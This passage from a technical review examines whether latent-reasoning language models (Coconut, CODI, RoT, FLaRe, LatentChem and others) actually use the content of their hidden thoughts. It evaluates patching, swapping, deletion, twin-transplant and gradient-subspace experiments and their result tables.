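Chang and colleagues' edits are good evidence that changing early thoughts can steer the answer, but weaker evidence that early thoughts are special, because they don't report the same edits on later thoughts. They also chose directions that should affect the answer, and don't report the effect of an equally large edit in a random direction.

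Two attempts to improve the models allow a partial comparison of early and late thoughts. Editing the second thought raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points on three arithmetic test sets. A different method, which moved the average of the last two thoughts toward the representation the model would have at that point in a written solution, raised it by 0.7 to 1.5 points. The gains are about the same, so they don't show that early thoughts have more influence.

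Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues found the intermediate results of three-step problems in CODI's third and fifth thoughts (*Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*). Which thoughts matter seems to depend on the model, the task and the method, and little evidence supports a general rule that the early ones matter most.

### Keys, values and hidden states

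None of this shows how a thought reaches the answer. At each layer, a transformer computes a key and a value for every position and stores both in a cache. Each later position uses the keys to compute attention weights, then takes an average of the values with those weights. One position receives the thought directly as its input, but later positions can access it only through the cache.

Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, tested these parts separately in a GPT-2 CODI model. In one example, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, which leaves 13 balls. In a second problem, she has 11 red balls left after the gift and the same 8 blue ones, so the answer is 19. The researchers copied parts of the second problem's cache into the run on the first and checked whether 19 became the most probable of a few candidate answers.

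| Values copied at the last latent step | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| Layers 8 to 11 | 99.6% |
| Layers 8 and 9 | 88.3% |
| Layers 10 and 11 | 2.9% |
| Layers 0 to 7 | 0.8% |

(GPT-2 has twelve layers, numbered from 0. In these tests, the researchers also copied the current hidden state, which had little effect by itself.)

Most of the effect therefore comes from the values in layers 8 and 9. Copying the keys alone had little effect. The number of thoughts copied also mattered. Copying the cache entries for the last position alone switched 20% of the answers, while copying those for the last three or more switched at least 98%.

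Ding and colleagues also replaced parts of the cache with entries from an unrelated problem of the same form. After they replaced the values in layers 8 to 11, the model favored the original answer in only 21% of cases. Replacing the keys changed none of the answers. The thoughts in this model can therefore determine the answer and, in their normal place, are needed for it.

The result for the keys may be partly due to the choice of test problems. The problems came from three templates, about balls, books and coins, but the two problems in each of these swaps shared a template and differed only in their numbers. If the keys mainly encode where to find each kind of information, they would hardly differ between such problems, and swapping them would have no effect even if attention relied on them heavily. Swapping keys between problems with different wording would be a fairer test.

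It is also unclear what the values contain. When the second problem had the same answer but different intermediate quantities, copying its values made that answer win only 40% of the time. Even when the two problems shared the numbers of red balls left and blue balls, as well as the answer, but started from different numbers (such as 15 − 4 instead of 13 − 2), the rate was only 33%. Ding and colleagues conclude that the values hold a record tied to the whole problem rather than a reusable slot for the answer.

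These findings are compatible with the causal tracing results. Aswal and colleagues replaced the hidden state at a given layer, which also changes the keys and values that the network computes from it in the following layers. *SCIT* found little effect from the hidden state at the current latent step, but that result does not cover the states at all the thought positions. The forum post *Latent Reasoning Sprint #4* describes a similar contrast in CODI, where steering worked through the cache but not through hidden states.

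### The same recipe, a different mechanism

The detailed mechanism is specific to one trained model. Ding and colleagues trained three more CODI-style models that solved the problems well. In these, copying the values of layers 8 and 9 switched only 5% to 14% of the answers. Copying the whole cache, including the entries for the question, switched 87% to 91%, but copying the entries for only the question or only the thoughts did not have such a large effect. A researcher who studied only one of these models could easily mistake an accident of training for a property of CODI.

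Model size also mattered. On arithmetic problems of this kind, the thoughts still carried the effect in Llama models with one billion parameters. In models with eight billion, copying the question's cache entries switched every answer on the main tasks, while copying the thoughts' entries switched none. On two-step arithmetic, the larger model already favored the correct answer on all 32 problems before its first latent step. Zeroing the thoughts' cache entries afterward did not reduce accuracy, but zeroing the question's entries reduced it to 42%.

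This fits the tracing experiments, where Coconut's and CODI's thoughts had weaker effects on Llama than on GPT-2, and perhaps the lower flip rates in stronger models. One plausible reason is that a larger network can do more in a single pass, so short problems leave little for the thoughts to add. Larger models might still use the thoughts on harder problems, but these experiments don't test that.

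### Uneven steps are not graded steps

Coconut's third, fifth and sixth thoughts score 0.40, 0.21 and 0.07, so some thoughts matter more than others on average. Such a decline doesn't establish that the model uses its thoughts by degrees, because each thought could still be decisive on some problems and irrelevant on the rest, as in the patchy model.

The layout that Cywiński and colleagues found shows how this could happen. If the fifth thought holds the second intermediate value, it could be essential on problems with three steps and unnecessary on problems with two. Suppose that 20% of the problems have three steps, and that zeroing this thought changes the answer on all of them and on no others. The flip rate would be 20%, which looks like weak influence, even though the thought is either essential or unnecessary on each problem.

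Conversely, six thoughts could have identical flip rates while each shifts the probability of the answer a little on every problem. These experiments mostly measure how influence is spread across steps, which is separate from whether any one step has a graded effect. They can't test for a graded effect because they replace a thought, or part of it, at a single strength. The experiments that scale particular directions within a thought come closer to doing so.

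## Does the model use what a thought contains, or only its presence?

A model that fails without its thoughts may have lost information about the problem, or only a signal that it learned to expect. The thoughts always come between the question and the answer during training, so the model can learn to treat any vectors in those positions as a cue to answer in a certain way, like the placeholder model described earlier. Deleting the thoughts removes both their content and the cue, so researchers have tried replacing them instead. In several models, another problem's thoughts work about as well as the right ones, as in the swaps by Zhang and colleagues. In others, mostly on arithmetic, changing what a thought contains changes the answer.

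### Replacing a thought instead of deleting it

Four interventions help to separate content from presence:

- Swapping gives the model another problem's thoughts, which keeps the cue but supplies the wrong content.
- A constant thought, usually an average over many problems, keeps the cue but carries no information about the particular problem.
- Size-matched noise is a random vector as long as an ordinary thought. It tests whether any vector of the right length is enough.
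- Deletion removes the content and the cue.

The accuracy that a model loses through deletion then splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{normal}} - A_{\text{deleted}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{normal}} - A_{\text{constant}})}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{constant}} - A_{\text{deleted}})}_{\text{presence}}.$$

The placeholder model loses 100 points, all from losing the thought's presence. This split between presence and content is only rough, because an average thought may be unfamiliar to the model, and any resulting harm would count as lost content.

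Swapping thoughts between problems is a harsher test than removing them, since wrong content can mislead a model that would do well with none. But swapping can miss content that matters. If a model's thoughts are nearly the same for every problem, swapping them changes very little. And because the model can usually still read the question, it may use its thoughts but rely on the question when the two disagree.

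### Intermediate results in CODI

Cywiński and colleagues provide the clearest case of a model using the content of particular thoughts. They gave a Llama CODI model three-step word problems built from 20 templates. In one, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 people, so the steps give 8, 16 and 24. The model stored the first two results in its third and fifth thoughts.

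The researchers replaced one thought at a time with an average of thoughts from other problems. At the third and fifth positions, accuracy stayed the same if those problems had the same intermediate results, and fell noticeably if they had different ones. At the other positions, neither replacement changed accuracy.

They then tested whether the answer changed in the predicted way. Suppose the fifth thought comes from problems whose second result was 20. A model that uses this thought should answer 8 + 20 = 28 instead of 24. The model gave the predicted answer much more often after this kind of replacement than after a random one, so disruption alone doesn't explain the effect. But it still didn't give that answer very often, perhaps because the question still pointed to the original one.

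Another experiment hid the numbers in the question by averaging the model's activations over 50 versions of each template. With only the type of problem to go on, the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original thoughts raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Thoughts averaged from other problems with the same intermediate results worked just as well, and thoughts with different results didn't help at all. The intermediate results therefore account for most of what these thoughts contribute.

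The latent thoughts improve accuracy only modestly, however. Cywiński and colleagues trained this kind of model to answer either with or without them. On the standard arithmetic test, it scored 41.6% with latent thoughts and 36.7% without. The gain was larger on MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems (83.3% against 67.8%), but CommonsenseQA showed no gain. The patching experiments used templates with a fixed number of steps, which made it easier to find where the model stored each result.

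### When any problem's thoughts will do

The sharpest contrast between content and presence comes from Render-of-Thought (RoT), a model that reasons with continuous visual features. It is trained on written solutions that have been turned into images, and learns to produce vectors that match the features of those images. *CALR* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied all four interventions to RoT and to DLR-SFT, a similar model whose thoughts come from a fixed set of codes.

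| Thoughts supplied | Accuracy, RoT | Accuracy, DLR-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| The problem's own | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Another problem's | 0.42 | about 0.53 |
| Constant | 0.43 | about 0.53 |
| Size-matched noise | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.01 | 0.51 |

RoT can answer almost nothing without its thoughts, but thoughts from any other problem work as well as its own. The whole 42-point loss therefore depends on whether thoughts are present, not on which problem they came from. Unlike in the placeholder model, replacing the thoughts with noise of the right length hurts RoT as much as deleting them. A decoder trained to turn such features back into text also recovered no reasoning from RoT's thoughts.

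DLR-SFT fails in the opposite way. Its thoughts contain recoverable reasoning, but the model answers from the question. Its accuracy fell to 0.01 when Wei and colleagues hid the question at the answering stage and left the thoughts in place.

An accuracy of 0.01 is suspiciously low for RoT, because the question is still in its input. Even GPT-2 solves about 17% of arithmetic problems when trained to answer immediately. Deletion and noise may therefore prevent RoT from producing a usable answer, rather than only making it solve the problem without its latent thoughts.

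Wei and colleagues set two requirements for latent reasoning. Disabling the thoughts must change the probabilities of the answers, and a decoder must be able to recover a valid solution from the thoughts. RoT meets only the first. But a model could meet both without using the solution, if it needed the thoughts only as a cue and they happened to contain readable reasoning. Swapping the thoughts would reveal this.

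### A change of format in chemistry

Deleting thoughts can also lower a score by changing how a model presents its answer. In *Reasoning or Just Prompting?*, Lu, Li and Bian (2026) studied LatentChem, which produces ten latent thoughts before it describes a molecule or proposes an improved one. They scored descriptions of 200 molecules with METEOR, which measures how closely a text matches the wording of a reference. Swapping the thoughts changed the score by only −0.0024 (95% confidence interval −0.0086 to 0.0035), but deleting them reduced it from 0.156 to 0.061.

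Much of this loss comes from the format. With its thoughts, LatentChem usually puts the whole description in its final answer, which averages 123 words. Without them, it first writes numbered steps and then gives a final answer of about 17 words. The total length hardly changes, but METEOR scores only the final answer. Asking for a descriptive paragraph closed 57% of the gap. An AI judge that read the complete responses found no clear difference in chemical correctness between those with and without thoughts.

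Lu and colleagues compare the thoughts to a soft prompt, a learned sequence of vectors that steers a model's responses and is the same for every input. To test this, they averaged the thoughts from 40 other molecules and gave every problem the same average sequence. LatentChem's scores on the description task and six molecule-improvement tasks were between 97% and 102% of normal.

Swapping was a mild test in this model, because its thoughts were nearly the same for every molecule. On the description task, a typical swap changed them by about 8% of their usual size, and even noise of 25% did almost no harm. Lu and colleagues therefore trained models whose thoughts varied more between molecules, but swapping still changed the description scores by less than 0.5%. Models that learned one soft prompt for all molecules did about as well as latent reasoning, scoring 0.577 against 0.573 when both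 had staged training.

Although the scores stayed stable, most of the outputs changed. After a swap, only 16.5% of LatentChem's descriptions matched the originals word for word. The content of the thoughts thus had some influence, though a tiny disturbance is enough to change some of the wording in a text of over a hundred words. The content didn't make the descriptions better or move them toward the other molecule.

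### Chess and a disagreement about noise

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to choose chess moves after four latent thoughts, using a Coconut-style curriculum followed by reinforcement learning. The main measure is how many of its moves are legal, because the model found the best move only about 10% of the time at every stage.

| Thoughts supplied | Legal moves before reinforcement learning (100 positions) | Legal moves after it (1,000 positions) | Readable outputs after it |
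|---|---|---|---|
| The position's own | 48% | 56.7% | 100% |
| Average thought | 48% | 56.5% | 100% |
| Size-matched noise | 48% | 55.5% | 100% |
| None | 44% | 54.7% | 100% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 46.1% | 83.3% |
| Zeros | 1% | 11.3% | 19.0% |

Replacing the thoughts with the average thought or with noise made no statistically reliable difference. After reinforcement learning, deleting the thoughts lowered performance by two points, a small but probably real effect (p = 0.021). Only replacing them with zeros made performance collapse, mostly because the model stopped producing readable moves. Of the 190 readable outputs it still produced, 113 (59%) were legal, about the same as normal, so the zeros seem to have damaged the model's output format more than its chess ability.

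The thoughts also contained little about the board. Averaged over the four positions, thoughts from different boards had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction.

Another group tested Switch, a latent reasoning model for mathematics, and drew the opposite conclusion from a similar pattern. According to Kshirsagar, they used only problems that Switch had solved with its latent thoughts. Zeroing the thoughts reduced accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, skipping them reduced it by 19.0 points, and size-matched noise reduced it by 9.5 points. The group took this as evidence that the latent steps are necessary. Kshirsagar takes the chess results as evidence that content doesn't matter, and treats the larger effect of noise on Switch as an unresolved disagreement.

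Some of this disagreement comes from which cases the two studies count. On problems a model has already solved, a disturbance can only lower the score. The chess results include every position, so new legal moves offset lost ones. Kshirsagar's paired counts allow a fairer comparison on only the 567 positions where the model normally made a legal move.

| Intervention | Solved problems lost, Switch | Legal moves lost, chess |
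|---|---|---|
| Size-matched noise | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| Deletion | 19.0% | 7.8% |
| Zeros | 66.7% | 80.4% |

Counted this way, the effects of noise are fairly close. The Switch percentages would also fit a sample of only 21 problems, with 2, 4 and 14 losses, so few that the difference could easily be due to chance. In any case, noise can't settle the question of content, because it tests whether a model tolerates a meaningless vector, not whether it would follow a meaningful one from another problem.

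### Closing the other route

Latent reasoning models that work with images often don't use the content of their thoughts either. Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, replaced the latent states of several such models with states from a blank image, states from an example with a different answer, or noise. Accuracy often barely changed, and for one model, UniVLR, it changed by at most half a percentage point. While answering, these models could still get information directly from the image as well as from the latent states.

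Park and colleagues built a model, CVRR, without that route. It repeatedly updates the question's hidden states while rereading the image, then discards everything else that carries information about the image. On V*, a set of 191 questions about details in high-resolution images, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 14.0% when the final states came from an example with a different answer.

The design guarantees a large drop, so the drop is weak evidence of what the model learned. This is clearest on MMVP, where each question goes with two similar images that have different correct answers. Exchanging the states between the two images reduced accuracy from 73.3% to 26.7%. These figures add up to 100%, as they must if there are two possible answers and only the exchanged states carry information about the image, because the run with exchanged states is then the same as the normal run for the other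 image.

CVRR's continued accuracy under this restriction is more informative, because Park and colleagues retrained six other latent models with the same restriction and none scored above 39.8% on V*. A version of CVRR with no access to the image scored 37.2%, so the other models were passing hardly any useful visual information through their latent states. Forcing a model to depend on its latent states therefore doesn't ensure that it learns to put useful information in them.

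### Agents that are better off without a bad thought

Larger models can depend heavily on what their latent thoughts contain. In *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained models that switch between writing text, calling tools such as a Python interpreter, and reasoning in latent thoughts. They replaced the latent thoughts of two of these models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, while the models worked on problems from MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style math problems.

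| Intervention | Accuracy, 8 billion parameters | Accuracy, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 88.2% |
| Replace each thought with the nearest token embedding | 82.6% | 87.2% |
| Block latent reasoning, so the agent writes everything | 80.4% | 78.8% |
| Add noise twice as long as the thought | 66.4% | 70.2% |
| Replace with an average thought | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Replace with another problem's thoughts | 44.8% | 48.6% |
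| Replace with random token embeddings | 41.2% | 44.6% |

Swapping the thoughts lowered performance by about 40 points, but blocking latent reasoning lowered it by only 4 points in the smaller agent and 9 in the larger one. The agents therefore resemble the two-route model, which can work without its thoughts but uses them when they are present. Even an average thought was much worse than none. When the effect is split into content and presence, the presence part is −27 points for the smaller agent and −20 for the larger. A removal test alone would have missed most of the influence these thoughts can have.

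However, these thoughts are unusually close to words. Training pushes each one toward the embedding of the token it replaces, and substituting the nearest token embedding lowered performance by only one or two points. The agents may depend on their latent thoughts for much the same reason other models depend on written reasoning.

A fall in accuracy also doesn't show that the answers followed the swapped thoughts. Random token embeddings lowered accuracy slightly more than another problem's thoughts did, so some of the loss probably comes from disrupting the model.

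### The twin test

In a better test, researchers predict the answer that a replaced thought should produce. To do this, Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, changed one number in each arithmetic problem to create a twin with a different answer. In one problem, Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the question is how old he will be in 3 years. The answer is 21. In the twin, Ann is 8, so the answer is 19.

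They ran the model on the twin, saved its thoughts, and put them into a run on the original problem. If the model answers 19, it is following the transplanted thoughts. If it answers 21, it is following the question, and any other answer follows neither. A model that was merely confused by the transplant would rarely answer exactly 19. Because the two problems are nearly identical, the transplanted thoughts shouldn't be out of place in the new run.

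They tested 824 pairs with models based on Llama-3.2-1B. PCCoT is related to CODI and refines all its thoughts in parallel. FLaRe, their own model, uses flow matching to gradually turn random noise into eight latent vectors. The last column counts only pairs in which the model normally solves both problems, so that the transplanted thoughts come from a successful run.

| Model | Follows the question | Neither | Follows the thoughts, all pairs | Follows the thoughts, both problems solved |
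|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 0.2% | 2.5% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| CODI | 19.8% | 48.4% | 31.8% | 68.4% |
| PCCoT | 20.8% | 51.6% | 27.7% | 62.3% |
| Coconut | 29.5% | 63.2% | 7.3% | 19.2% |
| FLaRe | 8.7% | 51.6% | 39.7% | 91.4% |
| FLaRe after self-training | 15.0% | 47.7% | 37.3% | 76.1% |

The last column is the fairest comparison. Across all pairs, the model with written reasoning has an advantage because it received correct steps for the twin, while the latent models received their own thoughts, which were often wrong.

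CODI's answers follow the transplanted thoughts in about two thirds of the pairs it can solve, compared with only a fifth for Coconut. The CODI result agrees with the patching results of Cywiński and colleagues and extends them beyond templates. When Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts, Llama Coconut failed 70% of the problems it had solved, and Llama CODI failed 54%. Coconut's answers therefore seem to depend more on whether the thoughts are present, and CODI's more on what they contain. The transplant and removal tests used different trained copies of the models, so both tests need to be run on the same copies to check this difference.

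The twin test puts the thoughts in conflict with the question and records which one the answer follows, so CODI's 68.4% doesn't measure how much of its reasoning takes place in the thoughts. A model could use its thoughts on every problem and still detect when they don't fit the question. Like other flip rates, this measure can also miss shifts in probability that are too small to change the answer.

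### How reliance changes during training

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to use the content of its thoughts. Wei and colleagues explain this with the part of the loss that rewards correct answers, $-\log p(y \mid x, z)$, where $x$ is the question, $z$ the thoughts and $y$ the answer. The model sees both $x$ and $z$, so it can make this loss small even if

$$p(y \mid x, z) = p(y \mid x, z')$$

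for any two sets of thoughts, $z$ and $z'$, that it produces. Such a model ignores which problem the thoughts came from. It may still need some thoughts to be there, like RoT, or hardly need them at all, like DLR-SFT. Adding a second loss that makes the thoughts readable doesn't change this, because that loss affects what the thoughts contain and not whether the answer depends on it.

A model can become more accurate without relying more on its latent thoughts. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tested models throughout training instead of only at the end. They edited problems so that both the required reasoning and the correct answer changed, and checked whether the models responded. Accuracy could improve while the models became less responsive to these edits. On the graph task, replacing the thoughts with noise also had less effect as responsiveness declined.

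Jin and colleagues trained separate models on two versions of an arithmetic task, one with two answer options and one open-ended. When they intervened on all the thoughts, the models' sensitivity changed in opposite directions over training. This suggests the answer format affects how reliance develops. The graph task has two options and the usual arithmetic task is open-ended, so some of the difference between them in earlier experiments may come from the format rather than the reasoning.

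A model's response to an edited problem doesn't show whether it uses its thoughts. The model could work out the new answer directly from the edited question, or miss the edit because it relies on a shortcut in the question, whatever its thoughts contain. Telling these cases apart still requires intervening on the thoughts.

In the chess study, too, the model improved without making greater use of what its thoughts contained. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to about 60% during reinforcement learning, but the thoughts were almost identical across boards both before and after, with an average similarity of 0.992. The reinforcement learning updates acted only on the words after the thoughts, so they put little direct pressure on the thoughts to become more useful. Kshirsagar also tried a version in which the updates reached the thoughts, but it ended at 50% legal moves. That version replaced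 the hidden states with sampled tokens, which lowered its starting score to 44%, so the comparison doesn't show that useful content was impossible to learn.

Kshirsagar concludes that reinforcement learning made the model more robust to disruption. When its thoughts were replaced with zeros, the model kept 9 of its 58 legal moves after reinforcement learning, compared with 1 of 48 before. That is a larger share, but the number of positions that went from legal to illegal was about the same (49 after, 47 before). The conclusion therefore depends on whether one compares shares or numbers of positions, and it concerns an input that the model never receives in normal use.

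FLaRe shows that the same change can even look like an increase on one measure and a decrease on another. In its self-training stage, the model generates thoughts for new questions and learns from the thoughts that decode to the correct answer.

| Thoughts supplied | Accuracy before self-training | Accuracy after self-training |
|---|---|---|
| The question's own | 55.3% | 59.1% |
| Average thought | 47.4% | 47.3% |
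| None | 40.6% | 39.3% |
| Another question's | 5.9% | 21.6% |

After self-training, deleting the thoughts lowered the model's score by 19.8 points, up from 14.7. But swapping them lowered it by 37.5 points, down from 49.4, and the model followed its twin's thoughts less often (76.1% of solved pairs, down from 91.4%). Ouali and colleagues say that the model relies a little more on the question. It also benefits more from its own thoughts. Both can be true if self-training taught the model to make better thoughts and to give less weight to those that don't fit the question. That may be an improvement, even though the twin test alone would suggest that reliance on the thoughts had fallen.

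Researchers can also deliberately make a model rely more on its thoughts. Cui and colleagues did this on the graph task by changing Coconut's training stages, and Park and colleagues did it by removing the route to the answer that bypasses the thoughts. Similarly, Wei and colleagues trained their model, CALR, with a separate reader that has to produce both the answer and the written solution from the thoughts, without seeing the question. The reader stays fixed while the model learns, so the model can reduce the loss only by producing thoughts with the right content. On GSM8K-Aug, CALR solved 63.8% of the problems and RoT 37.8%, with 32 thoughts each. The two models differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a model can learn to put more content in its thoughts without losing accuracy.

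## Does the influence sit in a few directions?

Swapping or deleting a thought changes all its numbers at once, 768 in GPT-2 and 2,048 in Llama, but the answer may depend on only a few combinations of those numbers. Aswal and colleagues looked for such combinations to explain why removing the thoughts makes so little difference on the graph task. Either the thoughts can't influence the answer, or their influence is too small to notice when the whole thought changes.

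They conclude that the influence sits in a small part of each thought, and that models use their thoughts by degrees. Their arithmetic results support the first conclusion for some models. On the graph task, they found directions that can change the answer when exaggerated, but this doesn't show that the models normally use those directions.

### Finding the sensitive directions

The method starts from the loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ on problem $i$, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. For each thought $h_{i,t}$, Aswal and colleagues compute the gradient

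$$g_{i,t} = \nabla_{h_{i,t}}\mathcal{L}_i,$$

a vector that points in the direction in which a small change to the thought would raise the loss fastest. They collect the gradients for step $t$ in a matrix, with one row per problem. A singular value decomposition then finds the direction that accounts for the most energy (the sum of the squared gradient lengths), then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the rest, and so on. They keep just enough directions to reach 95% of the energy. These directions span the gradient subspace, and their number is its rank.

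Each thought then splits into a part inside the subspace, $h^B$, and the remainder, $h^\perp$. The researchers multiply only the part inside by a factor $\alpha$:

$$h' = h^\perp + \alpha h^B = h + (\alpha - 1)h^B.$$

A factor of 0 removes that part, 1 leaves the thought unchanged, and larger factors, up to 100, exaggerate it. As a control, they do the same with random subspaces of the same rank.

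Suppose a thought had only two numbers, and the gradients on two problems were (5, 1) and (−5, 1). The first number contributes 25 + 25 = 50 to the energy and the second contributes 1 + 1 = 2. The first direction holds 50/52, or 96%, of the energy, and the subspace has a rank of one. Increasing the first number raises the loss on one problem and lowers it on the other, but the method measures only how sensitive the loss is.

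For the thought (1, 10), the part inside the subspace is (1, 0), about a tenth of the thought's length. Multiplying that part by 0 gives (0, 10), and multiplying it by 2 gives (2, 10). Multiplying it by 50 gives (50, 10), which is about five times as long as the original thought and points almost entirely in the sensitive direction.

A gradient shows how the loss would change if a thought moved in some direction, but not whether thoughts differ in that direction from one problem to the next. If the first number in a thought were 1 on every problem, it would carry no information about the problem, even if the loss were very sensitive to it.

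Mathematicians use the same technique, called active subspaces, to simplify functions with many inputs. *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (2013) shows that such a function varies more, on average, along the directions with the most gradient energy. *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (2014) analyzes how many sampled gradients a good estimate requires. The number of samples matters here because a few problems may supply nearly all the gradient energy.

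### What the ranks count

The table gives the average rank across steps.

| Model | Graph task, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, GPT-2 | Graph task, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 11.8 | 127.0 | 2.0 | 302.5 |
| Mixed-curriculum Coconut | 15.5 | 121.7 | 1.0 | 304.2 |
| CODI | 32.8 | 36.2 | 2.0 | 167.7 |
| Pause model | 16.3 | 141.6 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

For GPT-2 Coconut, the subspace takes up 1.5% of the dimensions on the graph task and 17% on arithmetic. Aswal and colleagues conclude from such figures that the influence is concentrated. They suggest that CODI's rank stays low on GPT-2 arithmetic because its training adjusts only a small set of added weights.

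But the rank depends on how much the gradients differ between problems. It isn't the number of directions that matter on a given problem, because each problem contributes a single gradient at each step and so can add only one direction.

It also depends heavily on the problems a model gets wrong. The gradient's length is roughly proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. Other things being equal, a problem with $p = 0.001$ has a gradient about a thousand times as long as one with $p = 0.999$, so it contributes about a million times as much energy.

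If the gradients come from the test problems, the low ranks on the graph task may mostly reflect how few problems produced a sizable gradient. The Llama models each got one or two of the 500 test problems wrong, and their ranks are also between one and two. On GPT-2, Coconut got 10 wrong, mixed-curriculum Coconut 20, the pause model 23 and CODI about 100, and their ranks increase in the same order. Scaling every gradient to the same length before computing the ranks would give each problem equal weight. On arithmetic, every model gets hundreds of problems wrong, so a shortage of errors can't explain the ranks there.

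Aswal and colleagues repeated the analysis, computing the loss on the model's own answer instead of the correct one, and describe the results as nearly identical. This doesn't solve the problem, because confident answers still produce tiny gradients. The results also differ in places. For the Llama pause model on the graph task, scaling by a factor of 50 changed none of the answers with the original subspace and all of them with the new one. On GPT-2, the two tables of ranks match in every digit even though the subspaces overlap only partly, so one table is probably a copy of the other.

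Some concentration is normal in language models. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied four ordinary models with seven to nine billion parameters. They measured how strongly the next-token probabilities respond to movement in each direction of a hidden state. To count the directions that matter, they used the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

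where each $\lambda_i$ is the sensitivity along one direction. The ratio is 1 if a single direction has all the sensitivity, and $n$ if $n$ directions share it equally. In the two-number example, where the sensitivities are 50 and 2, it is 1.08.

The medians for the four models were between 23 and 47 directions, or about 1% of the total, and the directions changed with the context. These figures aren't directly comparable with the ranks above, since they describe one context at a time and use a different cutoff. But they show that a model can have a small sensitive subspace without latent reasoning. To show that latent thoughts concentrate influence more than usual, one would have to apply the same measure to ordinary positions in the same model, such as the last word of the question.

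### Removing the subspace

On the graph task, removing the gradient subspace made almost no difference. The largest loss was 0.6 percentage points, for CODI on GPT-2. GPT-2 mixed-curriculum Coconut, which loses 4.2 points when all its thoughts are missing, lost nothing. Aswal and colleagues suggest that what this model depends on is spread throughout the thought.

The arithmetic results vary more.

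| Model | Normal accuracy | Without gradient subspace | Without random subspace | Without any thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 35.7% | 9.2% | 34.6% | 7.7% |
| Mixed-curriculum Coconut, GPT-2 | 30.8% | 9.9% | 28.9% | 39.1% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 41.8% | 35.7% | 41.6% | 24.8% |
| Pause model, GPT-2 | 26.4% | 23.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, Llama | 33.2% | 31.3% | 33.4% | 12.1% |
| Mixed-curriculum Coconut, Llama | 51.7% | 50.9% | 51.7% | 49.4% |
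| CODI, Llama | 44.4% | 11.3% | 44.6% | 23.5% |
| Pause model, Llama | 26.8% | 25.6% | 26.9% | 3.9% |

GPT-2 Coconut provides the best evidence for concentration. Removing about a sixth of the dimensions does nearly as much harm as removing all the thoughts, while removing an equal number of random dimensions costs only about a point. The amount removed can't explain the difference. The gradient subspace contains 37% of a thought's length, and a random subspace of the same rank contains about

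$$\sqrt{127/768} \approx 41\%.$$

So which directions the researcher removes matters a great deal. It is less clear whether the model needs the information about the problem in those directions or only a cue. Replacing that part of the thought with its average, or with the same part from another problem, would distinguish these possibilities.

On Llama, the same test gives a very different result for Coconut. Removing the gradient subspace lowers performance by only 1.9 points, while removing all the thoughts lowers it by 21.2, even though the subspace has about 300 dimensions and contains 57% of a thought's length. Most of what this model needs must either lie outside the subspace or be available in more than one place. The pause model shows the same pattern.

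After correction for the number of tests, all four models had statistically reliable losses on GPT-2, but only CODI did on Llama. The concentration that Aswal and colleagues describe is therefore a property of particular trained models, although they write that the Llama arithmetic models show no noticeable deviations from their GPT-2 counterparts.

### When damaged thoughts are worse than none

Removing part of each thought cut the accuracy of GPT-2 mixed-curriculum Coconut by 21 points, but removing the thoughts altogether raised it by 8 points. It therefore seems odd to conclude from the 21-point drop that the model needs the part that was removed.

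The likely reason, as suggested earlier, is that this model writes out its solution when it has no thoughts. Removing the subspace leaves all six thoughts in place, so the model probably still answers immediately, but from damaged thoughts.

With the subspace removed, it scores 9.9%, close to ordinary Coconut's 9.2%, which fits this explanation. The model therefore does not need its thoughts, but it depends on them when they are present, much like the agents that Zou and colleagues tested.

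CODI on Llama also scores lower with damaged thoughts (11.3%) than with none (23.5%). In both models, removing the thoughts understates how much the answers depend on them in a normal run.

### Amplification on the graph task

Removal had almost no effect on the graph task, so the case for graded use there depends on amplification. Each cell in the table gives the share of GPT-2 answers that changed when the researchers scaled the gradient subspace, followed by the share for a random subspace.

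| Factor | Coconut | Pause model | Mixed-curriculum Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 0.4% / 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 0.6% / 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 1.0% / 0.1% | 2.0% / 39.7% | 0.6% / 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.2% / 0.0% | 2.0% / 0.2% | 43.6% / 100% | 1.2% / 0.7% |
| 25 | 2.4% / 0.3% | 13.0% / 1.0% | 98.8% / 100% | 0.8% / 0.7% |
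| 50 | 17.2% / 0.3% | 29.6% / 1.0% | 100% / 100% | 0.8% / 1.0% |
| 100 | 34.4% / 1.2% | 49.4% / 1.1% | 100% / 99.7% | 1.2% / 0.9% |

The gradient directions clearly have more effect than random ones in Coconut and the pause model, but only at large factors. CODI's answers hardly change. Mixed-curriculum Coconut is more sensitive to random directions at factors of 5 and 10.

The results from that model also show that a high flip rate needn't mean a push steers the answer. The graph task has two options, so a push unrelated to the answer should leave the original choice unchanged about half the time. When a random push changes all 500 answers, the model has probably stopped giving either option.

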